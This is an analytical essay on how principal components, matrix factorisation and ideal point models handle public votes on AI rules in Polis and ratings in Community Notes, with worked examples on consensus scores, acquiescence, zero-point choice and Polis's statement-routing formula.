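### Why principal components suit yes-or-no votes badly

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to all three steps. He calls the filling of gaps crude and says it credits participants with opinions they never expressed. K-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own position. He also points out that principal component analysis "is not designed for binary data". Polis votes have a third value, pass, but three values are still far from the continuous measurements that suit the method.

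*Dimensionality Reduction for Binary Data through the Projection of Natural Parameters* (2015) calls principal component analysis "conceptually unappealing" for yes-or-no answers because it implicitly minimises squared errors. Suppose agreement is coded as 1 and disagreement as −1, and a model predicts 2 for someone who agreed. The prediction is confident and on the right side, but its squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1, the same as for a prediction of 0, halfway between agree and disagree. A logistic model instead turns the 2 into an 88% chance of agreeing and the 0 into a 50% chance. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, which is 0.13 for the 2 and 0.69 for the 0.

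Yes-or-no votes can also produce axes that aren't there. Suppose people's votes on medical advice depend only on where they fall on a line from permissive to cautious. 90% accept a rule that the AI should add a warning, and the most cautious 10% also accept a rule that it should give no medical advice. The correlation between the two votes is only 0.11, even though a single axis explains both. Two rules accepted by the same half of the participants would have a correlation of 1. Principal component analysis works from these correlations (or the closely related covariances), so it may need a second component to separate popular rules from unpopular ones.

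Brazill and Grofman (2002), in *Factor analysis versus multi-dimensional scaling*, simulated yes-or-no votes with a known structure. Standard factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, produced extra dimensions that were artefacts. Polis always draws two axes, so part of its vertical axis could be such an artefact. This risk applies to the AI exercise, where most rules had broad support but some did not.

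de Leeuw (2006), in *Principal component analysis of binary data by iterated singular value decomposition*, avoided the problem by moving the calculation onto the scale inside the S-shaped curve, and applied this method to votes in the US House from 2001. The 2015 paper also avoids the problem, but it keeps a newcomer's position as a weighted sum of their votes, as in the ordinary method, so the software can place them without refitting the model.

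Grossi objects in principle, without showing how far a typical Polis map is from the one a logistic method would draw. Polis can also reasonably consider speed, because it redraws the map while people are voting. It starts each calculation from the previous components, so adding a few new votes takes little computation.

### Fitting only the recorded votes

A low-rank model doesn't need a full table. The best-known example is Community Notes (originally Birdwatch), the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), where users write notes that correct misleading posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Although these users rate notes rather than rules for AI, their ratings form the same kind of table, with one row per rater, one column per note and very few filled cells.

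Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating with this formula:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is a constant for the whole table. The rater's intercept i_u is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful, and the note's intercept i_n is higher for notes that raters find helpful whatever their viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the axis. Take μ = 0.2, i_u = 0.1, i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. The predicted rating for a rater at 0.8 is then 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which means helpful. For a rater at −0.8 with the same intercept, it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is close to unhelpful.

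To find these numbers, the software starts from rough guesses and adjusts them in small steps to reduce a total loss:

loss = sum of (rating − prediction)² over the recorded ratings + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts, including μ) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The loss doesn't include empty cells. The two penalties keep the numbers small unless the ratings justify larger ones. Suppose a rater has rated a single note whose factor is 0.5, and the intercepts leave 0.5 of the rating unexplained. A rater factor of 1 would explain the rest exactly, but the penalty reduces it to 0.89. With ten such notes, it would be 0.99. The penalty on a person stays the same while the evidence grows with each rating, so it mostly affects people with few ratings.

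Without some constraint, the model would have too little data to work with. In the early Birdwatch data, the median rater had rated eight notes and the median note had four ratings. Wojcik and colleagues kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. This left 3,261 raters and 7,088 notes, with ratings in about 0.5% of the cells. The remaining raters averaged 38 ratings each, the same as the average number of votes per participant in the AI exercise. But the remaining notes averaged only 18 ratings each, while statements in the AI exercise averaged about 139 votes.

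Leaving out the empty cells also makes very large tables manageable. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the formula with two factors to 212.9 million ratings by about 1.07 million people on 2.33 million notes. The full table would have some 2.5 trillion cells, but their program used only a list of the recorded ratings and finished in about three hours on one graphics processor. Since a map with two factors can be rotated, they then rotated theirs so that the notes differed most along the first axis, as principal component analysis does automatically.

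The penalties can also influence the shape of the map. In Birdwatch, the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. Wojcik and colleagues chose this so that the model would explain ratings by viewpoint as far as possible before attributing them to a note's general helpfulness. This is a cautious rule for deciding which notes to publish, but it may exaggerate the division between raters. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) report an observation by Max Nickel and Smitha Milli that the fitting can produce polarised factors even when the votes contain no polarisation. They present this as their best understanding and don't demonstrate it, but it is plausible because a large factor is penalised less than an equally large intercept. Anyone using the formula to describe public opinion on AI rules could try more equal penalties and check whether the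 division remains.

### The same formula in both traditions

Matrix factorisation has a logistic version that predicts a probability instead of a rating:

P(agree) = F(μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n)

F is the logistic curve from the roll-call models. Setting μ and the voter's intercept to zero, the statement's intercept to −α, and the factors to the ideal point x and the discrimination β reduces the model to F(βx − α), the standard ideal point model.

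Bergner, Halpin and Vie (2023), in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering*, show that several familiar models from educational testing belong to this family. They differ only in which terms they include:

| Terms inside the curve | Name in educational testing | Counterpart for votes |
|---|---|---|
| i_u + i_n | Rasch model | Some voters agree more often, and some statements are more popular |
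| i_n + one product | Two-parameter logistic model | One-dimensional ideal point model |
| i_n + several products | Multidimensional two-parameter model | Ideal point model with several dimensions |
| μ + i_u + i_n + one or more products | No standard name | Logistic version of the Community Notes formula |

The Community Notes formula has one term that the ideal point model lacks, an intercept for each voter, which can capture a tendency to agree with nearly everything. In an ideal point model, that tendency can affect only the voter's position, and may push them towards whichever end of the axis has people who agree with more of the statements.

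Apart from that term, the main differences are practical:

| | Polis | Community Notes | Bayesian ideal point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cells | Filled with the statement's average | Left out | Left out |
| Link between the formula and the vote | Straight line | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
| Restraint on extreme values | Seven-vote minimum | Penalties, plus minimum numbers of ratings | Priors |
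| Result | One position per person | One position per person | A range of plausible positions |

A normal (bell-shaped) prior centred on zero adds a squared term to the logarithm of the probability, and this term has the same form as the penalty. For the logistic version, the penalised estimate is therefore the most probable set of values in a Bayesian model with that prior. A Bayesian analyst also works out how probable the other values are.

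The two traditions pay different amounts of attention to uncertainty because they use the model for different purposes. *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that psychometricians usually want to learn about the people and the questions, so they care about the latent variables themselves. A recommender system only has to predict the missing cells well. If two sets of factors predict equally well, an online shop can use either, but an analyst describing public opinion has to say what the axis means and how certain each person's position on it is.

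Fitting everyone's position and every statement's parameters together also leads to what statisticians call the Neyman–Scott problem. Each new participant adds another position to estimate, so recruiting more people doesn't make the estimate of any one person's position much more precise, and errors in the positions carry over into the statements' parameters. More votes per person would help. Bergner and colleagues accept this weakness because the method is fast. They could fit models with up to 20 dimensions to data from an online course in a few minutes.

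Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix*, showed how to fill in a yes-or-no table and report margins of error, using the Rasch model and only the recorded cells. They used this method to compare US senators who never served together, such as Marco Rubio and Judd Gregg. It doesn't require the gaps to fall at random, and in the Senate data they don't, because senators have no votes after their terms end. But it assumes that a vote doesn't depend on whether it was recorded.

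The Senate example relied on party labels, which the AI exercise lacks. In the Rasch model, every statement has the same discrimination, so a yes always moves a voter the same way along the line. Chen and colleagues therefore recoded each vote as conservative or not, according to which party gave the bill more support. An analyst of the AI exercise would need a model with a separate discrimination for each statement, which can find the directions from the votes alone but requires more data.

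### Why Polis reports at least two groups

Positions on an axis are a matter of degree, but reports on Polis conversations often begin with the number of opinion groups. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Lodewijk Gelauff examined how reliable that number is. He found usable data online for 271 published conversations and analysed 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes, so the AI exercise was larger than most. The collection isn't a random sample, since it contains only conversations whose data Gelauff could find online, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

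The number of groups is always between two and five. The upper limit is lower in very small conversations, but it was five in every conversation that Gelauff analysed. The silhouette coefficient couldn't select a single group even if one were allowed, because it compares each participant's own group with the nearest other group.

K-means divides participants into groups even when there is no natural division between them. If their positions on an axis follow a bell curve, with most people in the middle and no gap, k-means with two clusters splits them at the average. The map then shows two groups whose centres are 1.6 standard deviations apart, although people just either side of the split have almost the same opinions.

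The number also depends on the history of the conversation. Polis recalculates the map repeatedly while votes arrive, and each calculation starts from the axes, group centres and number of groups that the last one left behind. Two conversations that end with identical votes could therefore end with different groups if the votes arrived in a different order. Gelauff tested how much this matters by applying Polis's own range of two to five groups to the final votes, without the earlier states:

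| Opinion groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated from the final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

The two methods gave the same number of groups in 70 of the 112 conversations for which Gelauff had both numbers. The recalculated number was higher in 33 and lower in nine. The random starting point explains little of this difference. When he ran the first round of principal component analysis from six random starts in each of 180 conversations, the grouping was identical in 97.8% of cases. The comparison shows that the final votes often don't determine the number of groups. It can't show that the recalculated numbers are better, and Gelauff doesn't argue that they are.

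Gelauff also tried to reproduce the group memberships that Polis had exported, but could not recover them in any meaningful way. The groups depend on earlier states of the calculation, and the export contains only the last one. One smaller problem is that Polis sets the votes on rejected statements to zero before it forms groups, but leaves the original votes in the exported file. Gelauff found several bugs in the code as well, so the dependence on earlier states may not be the only obstacle.

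Huang and colleagues' paper, which Gelauff lists among the reports that lead with the number of groups, found that the American participants formed two opinion groups. This is weaker evidence of two camps than it sounds, because Polis could not have reported one group, whatever the votes were. At most, the result means that two groups fit the map better than three, four or five when the calculation stopped. A fresh calculation changed the number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations in Gelauff's collection.

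The grouping can determine whether a moderately popular rule is chosen but hardly affects the most popular ones, because the team chose rules partly by whether both groups tended to accept them. If 95% of participants accept a rule, at least 90% of each half must accept it, however the participants are split into equal halves. If 60% accept it, acceptance could be 60% in both halves, or 100% in one and 20% in the other, depending on the split.

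The team published the votes, so analysts don't have to rely on the original groups. They can fit a logistic model to the recorded votes, plot participants' positions with margins of error, and check whether the positions form two separate clusters or a continuous spread.

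## Telling shared approval from division

Participants in the AI exercise agreed with most of the statements they saw. Huang and colleagues gave each statement a polarization index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The index is 0 if everyone agrees or everyone disagrees, and 1 if the two shares are equal. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement scores if, for example, 80% agree, 5% disagree and 15% pass.

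A vote for a popular rule can mean that the rule suits people of every view, or that it favours the voter's side of a divide. Low-rank models represent shared approval with the statement's intercept, and division with the product of the voter's position and the statement's discrimination.

Votes on near-unanimous rules reveal very little about where people fall on an axis. In the logistic model, the information a vote gives about someone's position is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is their chance of agreeing. This is 0.25 for a rule they are equally likely to accept or reject, but only 0.0475 for a rule they have a 95% chance of accepting. Even if both rules have the same discrimination, it takes more than five votes of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first.

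Popular rules also have few opponents to compare. On an average statement in the AI exercise, 5% opposition would be only about seven people. If half of the participants were on each side of an axis unrelated to the rule, the seven opponents would still split 5–2 or more unevenly 45% of the time, so an analyst who found such a split could not tell a slight leaning from chance.

### When agreeing is a habit

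Acquiescence is a tendency to answer "agree", "true" or "yes" whatever the question. Survey researchers can measure it by randomly giving each respondent one of two opposite versions of the same question. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, acquiescence raised the apparent prevalence of some beliefs by more than half (Hill and Roberts 2025, corrected for a coding error affecting 14 respondents). The effect was largest among younger people and among the very liberal and very conservative, so acquiescence may be related to politics.

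An ideal point model can mistake this habit for an opinion. Suppose that people differ only in how readily they agree and that statements differ only in how popular they are:

P(agree) = F(i_u + i_n)

A model without voter intercepts can reproduce these votes exactly by giving every statement a discrimination of 1 and using i_u as the voter's position. For a statement with i_n = 0, someone with i_u = 2 agrees 88% of the time and someone with i_u = 0 agrees 50% of the time. The map would place these two voters two units apart even though they hold no opposing opinions.

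The same mistake can occur in Polis because it subtracts each statement's average from the votes but not each voter's average. One warning sign is an axis whose weights are nearly all positive or nearly all negative, so that agreeing with almost any statement moves a person in the same direction. An axis of opinion should have both positive and negative weights if the list includes rules that appeal to each side.

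Adding a voter intercept is the usual remedy, but it can also remove a real opinion. If most of the statements restrict what an AI may do, someone who wants strict limits will agree with nearly all of them. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, show that the formula allows both readings. For any constant k:

i_u + f_u·f_n = (i_u + k·f_u) + f_u·(f_n − k)

Suppose a voter is at 1 with an intercept of 0, and two statements have factors of 1.5 and 0.5. Setting k = 1 raises the voter's intercept to 1 and lowers the factors to 0.5 and −0.5. The voter's position favours both statements in the first version but only one in the second, where the voter also tends to agree with statements in general. Both versions predict the same votes. The change does not affect the ranking of statements by intercept, but it does affect which statements appear to favour neither side.

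Pairs of opposite statements help separate real agreement from a habit of agreeing. The seed list included one such pair, on the common good and individual liberty. People who agreed with both may have done so out of habit, or because they think both values matter. Counting them in the published votes would give a rough idea of how common the habit was, but one pair is too little to correct each person's position for it.

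Acquiescence also makes a low polarization index harder to interpret. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, tested an agreement index on simulated voters who approved candidates at random. When nobody passes, this index equals 1 minus the average polarization index. It rose from 0.10 to 0.49 when the chance of approval fell from one half to one quarter, although the voters still had nothing in common except how often they approved.

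High approval rates have the same effect. If every participant in the AI exercise had agreed with a random seven in eight statements without reading them, the median polarization index would still have been about 0.25. Participants clearly did respond to content, because they rejected some statements outright, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", whereas random agreement would have given all statements similar support. But the index alone can't show how much of the agreement was shared opinion.

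Faliszewski and colleagues therefore prefer to measure agreement by the correlation between pairs of ballots, which is close to zero for random voters however often they approve. They measure polarization by how much this correlation rises when they sort the voters into two groups. By this measure, Polis conversations were particularly unpolarized compared with other real elections, so the broad agreement on Polis probably isn't just because people vote "agree" so often.

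### Group-aware consensus

To choose rules for the public constitution, Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus, a score that Small and colleagues had defined for Polis. For each opinion group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

P(agree) = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. Passes count toward the total number of votes, so they lower the score. The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate. If two groups each cast four votes on a statement, all in favour, the statement scores (5/6)² = 0.69. With five such votes from each group, it scores 0.73.

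Scores for all statements in the AI exercise ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The lowest-scoring rule that the team kept had a score of 0.723, which is above the median, so fewer than half of the statements qualified. The team chose this cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not as a standard of consensus set in advance. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted the lengths to be similar so that the training would be more likely to work.

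These invented examples show what the score measures. They assume two equal-sized groups and no passes, and they ignore the added 1 and 2.

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Overall agreement | Polarization index | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
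| 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The polarization index is the same whether a rule divides one group from the other or divides each group internally. Group-aware consensus distinguishes these cases, but it gives almost the same low score to a rule that splits the groups and a rule that both groups dislike. For two groups, the score equals m² − d², where m is the average of the two agreement rates and d is half the gap between them. A rule with rates of 100% and 60% scores 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.60, while a rule with 80% in both groups scores 0.64. The score therefore mostly measures average agreement, with a modest deduction for division between the groups.

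Anthropic wrote that it kept statements that passed a threshold of consensus within both groups, but the cut-off applied to the product of the two agreement rates rather than to each rate. A rule with agreement rates of 100% and 73% scores 0.73 and would have qualified, while a rule with 84% in both groups scores 0.71 and would not, even though its lower rate is higher. Since neither rate can exceed 100%, the cut-off still ensured that every rule the team kept had an estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in each group.

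The score also depends on how many groups the software finds, because each extra group multiplies it by another number below 1.

| Number of groups | Score if 85% agree in each group | Agreement needed in each group to score 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

Splitting a group can change the order of the rules as well as their scores, so a team that takes the top of the list might choose different rules. Suppose one rule has 90% agreement in group A and 80% in group B, and another has 80% in A and 88% in B. With two groups, the first rule scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70. If the software splits B into two groups with the same agreement rates, the second rule scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58, because B's agreement now counts twice. Polis often can't determine the number of groups from the final votes, so this could affect rules near the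 cut-off.

The process in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* avoids the double counting by ranking each answer by its lowest agreement rate in any group. Splitting a group into two identical halves leaves this score unchanged. However, one small group that strongly disagrees can give an answer a low rank, and agreement rates are least reliable in small groups. An appendix gives a more flexible formula, with one setting for how much extra weight the least favourable groups get and another for how much a group's size matters. It leaves the choice of measure open because the best one may depend on the situation.

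A rule could also score well because it is too vague to oppose. The public constitution asks the model to choose "the response that has the most good qualities", and people with very different ideas of good could all accept it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vague wording wins broader support. Language models wrote specific cases and played raters judging what a policy permits in each, and the policy's ambiguity was measured by how much the raters disagreed. In two large public discussions, one of them the Polis conversation on Uber, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This makes vagueness a less likely explanation for the broad agreement on AI rules, although the finding may not extend to the rules in the public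 constitution that are vaguer than most proposals for regulating taxis.

### Who counts as neutral

Community Notes looks for shared approval without dividing raters into groups. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that the system publishes notes with high intercepts, which serve as a measure of quality separate from ideology.

The same method can rank opinions. In a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), researchers fitted the Community Notes model to participants' statements and selected those with an intercept near 2 and a factor near 0. They also added statements with high agreement in every demographic group.

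Gamba and colleagues show that ranking by intercept requires a decision about who is neutral, and that the ratings can't supply it. They assume that ratings follow the Community Notes formula. Without the constant and the reviewers' intercepts, which don't affect the argument, a rating is:

r = i_n + f_u·f_n

A reviewer at zero rates each note at exactly its intercept, because the product is zero. Ranking notes by intercept therefore gives the same order as that reviewer's ratings.

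But the position of zero is arbitrary, as it is in ideal point models. Subtract any constant c from every reviewer's position and add c times each note's factor to its intercept:

r = (i_n + c·f_n) + (f_u − c)·f_n

The two terms with c cancel, so every rating stays the same. But the intercepts of notes with different factors move by different amounts, so for any two such notes, some value of c reverses their order. A method that uses only the ratings must give the same answer before and after the shift, so it can't recover the true order in both cases.

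Their example has three reviewers and two notes. Note A is better, with an intercept of 0.8, and leans left, with a factor of −1. Note B has an intercept of 0.6 and leans right, with a factor of 1.

| Reviewer's position | Position after a shift of 1 | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

After the shift, the intercepts are −0.2 for A and 1.6 for B, so B now ranks first, but all six ratings are unchanged. For example, the third reviewer's rating of A is −1.2 both before the shift (0.8 + 2 × (−1)) and after it (−0.2 + 1 × (−1)).

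Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005) call this freedom additive aliasing in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*. In their simplest model, every item has the same discrimination, so a shift changes all intercepts equally and preserves their order. The order becomes uncertain only when discriminations differ, as they must if some rules appeal more to one side than the other.

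### Why the software favours the average participant

In practice the software does return one ranking, because it applies an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared estimates. All shifts fit the ratings equally well, so the penalty alone determines which one the software returns. The part of the penalty on reviewers' positions is smallest when their average is zero. If quality is unrelated to leaning, the part on note intercepts is smallest with no shift, because any shift spreads the intercepts out. The software therefore places zero somewhere between the true neutral point and the average reviewer.

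With the scale of the positions held fixed, the compromise is:

c = average position / (1 + K)

K = (penalty on intercepts × number of notes × average squared factor) / (penalty on positions × number of reviewers)

In the example, the three reviewers' average position is 0.5. With equal penalties, K is 2/3 and c is 0.30. Gamba and colleagues also let the penalties set the scale, which lowers c to about 0.26. The estimated intercepts are then 0.54 for A and 0.86 for B. Any shift above 0.1 puts B ahead. The software therefore ranks B, the worse note, first because the reviewers lean right on average.

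The penalty does no harm to the ranking if the average reviewer is neutral and quality is unrelated to leaning. The proof also assumes that the notes lean neither way on average and that reviewers' readiness to approve is unrelated to their positions. If better notes tend to lean one way, the zero point can move even when the reviewers are balanced. Even a skewed set of reviewers can't reverse the order of two notes that lean equally, or of two whose quality differs by more than the shift can offset.

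Gamba and colleagues checked the result in simulations with 101 reviewers and 100 notes. When the average reviewer was neutral, the ten notes with the highest estimated intercepts had about 1% less total quality than the ten best notes. When the average reviewer was two standard deviations from neutral, they had 21% less. Penalising intercepts more heavily than positions, as Community Notes does, kept the zero point closer to neutral, but this helps only if quality is unrelated to leaning.

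### From fact-checks to rules for AI

The shift argument applies fully to votes on AI rules. The shift leaves the prediction for every cell in the vote table unchanged, so the argument also holds for a logistic model and for a table with missing votes. More participants or more votes would not help tell shared approval from division.

The formula for the zero point is less certain to carry over, because its proof assumes numerical ratings, very light penalties and no missing ratings. In a simulation with yes-or-no ratings and an average reviewer at 2, the theory predicted a zero point of 0.79, and two ways of estimating it gave 0.77 and 0.57. The zero point was still pulled towards the average, but the size of the pull was less certain.

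The larger difference is in what the intercept should measure. A fact-check note can be accurate or inaccurate whatever its readers think, so a pull towards the average reviewer is an error. "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" has no obvious quality that corresponds to accuracy. If the intercept is meant to measure only broad acceptability, the average person's view is a reasonable standard. A statement's average rating equals i_n plus the average position times f_n, which is the rating a participant at the average position would give. Gamba and colleagues make the same point about notes. The shift brings the ranking closer to the one that would satisfy the average reviewer, which is best for the public only if the reviewers represent the public.

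The same change of purpose affects another of their tests. They simulated ratings that fall with the squared distance between reviewer and note, and fitted the usual formula. The top ten notes fell 14% short even with a neutral average. The squared distance, (f_u − f_n)², contains the term f_n², which lowers the intercept of any note far from the centre, regardless of its quality. Lowering the intercept this way is a mistake if the aim is to find accurate notes, but it is arguably correct for AI rules, since a rule far from most people's views is less acceptable.

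The choice of zero point affects some rules' rankings more than others. In the earlier two-rule example, "No racist or sexist remarks" had an intercept of 3 and a discrimination of −0.5, while "Protect free speech" had −1 and 2. Shifting the zero point by c changes the intercepts to 3 − 0.5c and −1 + 2c, so "Protect free speech" ranks higher only if c exceeds 1.6. If positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 5% of participants are that far to the right. The most popular rules usually have high intercepts and low discriminations, so a shift is unlikely to move them from near the top. Moderately popular rules that lean in different directions can change places after a much smaller shift.

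The AI exercise ranked rules by group-aware consensus rather than by intercept. This score uses agreement rates, which don't change when the scale's zero point moves, but it has a neutral point of its own. If a group's agreement rate changes linearly with its average position, the average of two groups' rates is the rate for someone midway between them, whatever the groups' sizes. With 800 people centred at −0.5 and 200 at 2, the average participant is at 0 but the midpoint is at 0.75. Giving the smaller group this much influence protects minorities, which is the purpose of the score, but it is also a choice about whose view counts as neutral. That choice depends partly on where the clustering software divides the participants.

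### What a balanced sample or an outside anchor can repair

If the aim is broad acceptability, a sample that is representative on the axis in question solves much of the problem, because its average participant matches the average member of the public. The AI exercise matched US adults on demographics, but its screening questions selected people who already followed generative AI. If those people are more favourable to AI than the public is, the zero point shifts in that direction.

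A "balanced" sample can also mean one with equal numbers from each side, rather than one that represents the public. If 60% of the public is at −1 and 40% is at 1, a representative sample averages −0.2 and an equally divided one averages 0. The votes can't show which average should count as neutral. Each axis also has its own arbitrary zero, so a sample that is balanced on one axis may be skewed on another.

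Outside information can set the zero directly. Gamba and colleagues suggest having experts label some notes, which makes the experts' viewpoint the neutral one, or using signs of quality such as whether a note cites sources. There are few equivalents for AI rules. An analyst could score the rules for clarity or feasibility, but half the public could still find a clear and feasible rule unacceptable. An analyst who knew the participants' party could set zero midway between the average Democrat and the average Republican. This would make the choice of zero explicit, though someone who supports neither party might reasonably object.

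Analysts can also avoid choosing a zero by reporting predicted agreement at several positions on the axis. These percentages don't change when the scale shifts. In the earlier two-rule example, the rule against racist remarks had over 90% agreement at all three voters' positions, while agreement with the rule on free speech varied widely. A rule with high percentages at both ends must have a high intercept and a discrimination near zero, so the choice of neutral point hardly affects its rank. The percentages still assume that people who skipped a rule would have voted like others at the same position.

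## What a skipped vote can mean

Whether it is safe to guess a missing vote from the votes of similar people depends on why the vote is missing. If by chance someone was never shown a rule, they probably resemble the people who voted on it, but someone who read the rule and declined to answer may differ from those voters.

### How a cell comes to be empty

Most skipped votes in a large Polis conversation are on statements the participant never saw. As Small and colleagues point out, early participants miss statements written after they leave unless they return, and few do. According to Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse*, an average of 8.5% of participants came back an hour or more after their first session, although someone who returned on another device would count as a new participant.

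Moderators also control what people see. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* describes two settings. Under strict moderation, the default, participants see a statement only after a moderator accepts it. Under permissive moderation, they see it immediately, and a moderator can remove it later. If most participants arrive before a moderator accepts a statement, it will collect few votes however good it is.

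Moderators can't edit a statement, so they correct it by rejecting the original and posting a new version. Huang and colleagues, for example, reworded "Never sexually harass" as "The AI should never sexually harass users". If people could already vote on the original, someone who voted on it and left would have an empty cell for the new version, even though they had given their opinion.

Finally, people can quit while a statement is on the screen. The export does not record which statements each participant saw, so this looks the same as if Polis had never shown them the statement.

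Gelauff estimated how many statements each participant could have voted on in their first session. In 48 conversations people tended to vote on most of what was available, and in 64 open-ended ones they did not:

| | Short conversations | Open-ended conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Statements (median) | 85 | 208 |
| Votes in the first session (median) | 33 | 27 |
| Length of the first session (median) | 226 seconds | 226 seconds |
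| Share of available statements voted on (median) | 93% | 15% |

People spent the same time in short and long conversations, so the share of the list they completed depended mostly on its length. The shares are rough, because 4% of participants in the short conversations have more recorded votes than the estimated number of statements available. Gelauff suspects that people near the end of a list make an effort to finish it, but nobody has tested this in an experiment.

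The AI exercise resembles the open-ended conversations, since participants cast an average of 38 votes, equal to 14% of the final 275 statements. Under the instructions, participants could finish after voting on 40 rules. Many probably stopped around then because they were allowed to, which has little to do with their opinions on the rules they missed.

Cleaning the data can also remove all of a person's votes. The two opinion groups on Huang and colleagues' map have 1,094 members in total, 92 more than the 1,002 participants reported in the rest of the paper. The team probably later removed the extra 92 people as invalid. Dividing the votes among 1,094 people gives 35 each, close to the 34 that the paper reports.

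### How Polis chooses the next statement

Which statements people see before they leave depends on the priority that Polis gives each one. Small and colleagues published the formula, and Gelauff checked it against the source code:

a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)

p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

A is the number of agree votes so far, P is the number of passes, and S is the total number of votes, including disagrees. E, the extremity, is the distance from the centre of the opinion map to the point where someone would land if their only vote were to agree with this statement. The last factor is the temporary boost for new statements. A statement's chance of coming next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements the participant could still vote on.

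With E fixed at 1, the formula gives these values:

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3 |
| 10 agree | 25.4 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 7.6 |
| 10 disagree | 0.21 |
| 10 pass | 0.0017 |

After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up as one that everyone disagreed with, and after 30 votes it is 961 times as likely. Passes reduce a statement's chances more than disagreement does, because they both lower a and raise p. A statement with ten passes is 1/121 as likely to appear as one with ten disagrees.

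A few early passes can therefore make a statement very unlikely to be shown. If the first five people pass, its priority falls from 20.3 to 0.04, whereas five agrees would raise it to 54. Among 100 other statements with a priority of 5 each, the passed statement would come up about once in 12,000 draws. Because the priority never reaches zero, any accepted statement might still appear to any participant at any time, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* points out, but one with such low odds rarely will.

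The penalty exists because frequent passes suggest that a statement is unclear, irrelevant or unfocused, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*. The same page mentions a debate over whether people also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language. People might pass on the seed statement about "systemic biases in its decision-making algorithms" for this reason.

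Statements that separate people have higher extremity (E), which raises their priority. Raising E from 0 to 1 quadruples a statement's priority if its votes stay the same. This helps Polis place participants on the map after only a few votes. But Polis calculates E from the current map, so disagreements among early participants influence which statements later participants see.

Polis uses the same priorities for all participants, so the formula does not directly show a rule more often to its supporters. But it leaves unpopular rules with few votes, which makes their approval rates and discriminations less certain. Those votes also come disproportionately from people who vote a lot, because a low-priority statement is most likely to appear once someone has gone through the others.

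Polis gave every statement an equal chance of coming next until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. The AI exercise took place in 2023, between these two periods. It used a modified version of Polis, but the only change to the voting that Huang and colleagues describe is the 30-vote minimum, so it very probably used the weighted rule. This can be checked against the published votes, because under the weighted rule popular statements should have collected more votes than unpopular ones added at about the same time.

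The weighted rule might also encourage agreement. In Gelauff's collection, a majority agreed with 84% of participants' statements but only 70% of the organisers' opening seeds. Participants who keep seeing agreeable statements may feel pressure to write more of them. Another explanation is that organisers may be more willing to post divisive statements. Gelauff suggests comparing these figures with conversations from the period of the bug, but has not done so.

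### What a pass can mean

Polis records a pass as a vote, but the same button covers several different answers. The examples below use statements from the AI exercise:

| Reason for passing | Example |
|---|---|
| Indifference | Someone does not care whether the AI acts as if it has a human identity. |
| Uncertainty | Someone sees good arguments for and against protecting harmful speech. |
| Not understanding | Someone does not know what a systemic bias in an algorithm is. |
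| Rejecting the wording | Someone thinks that software can't wish for anything, so neither answer fits "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans". |
| Unwillingness to say | Someone opposes giving priority to marginalised communities but does not want to put that on record. |

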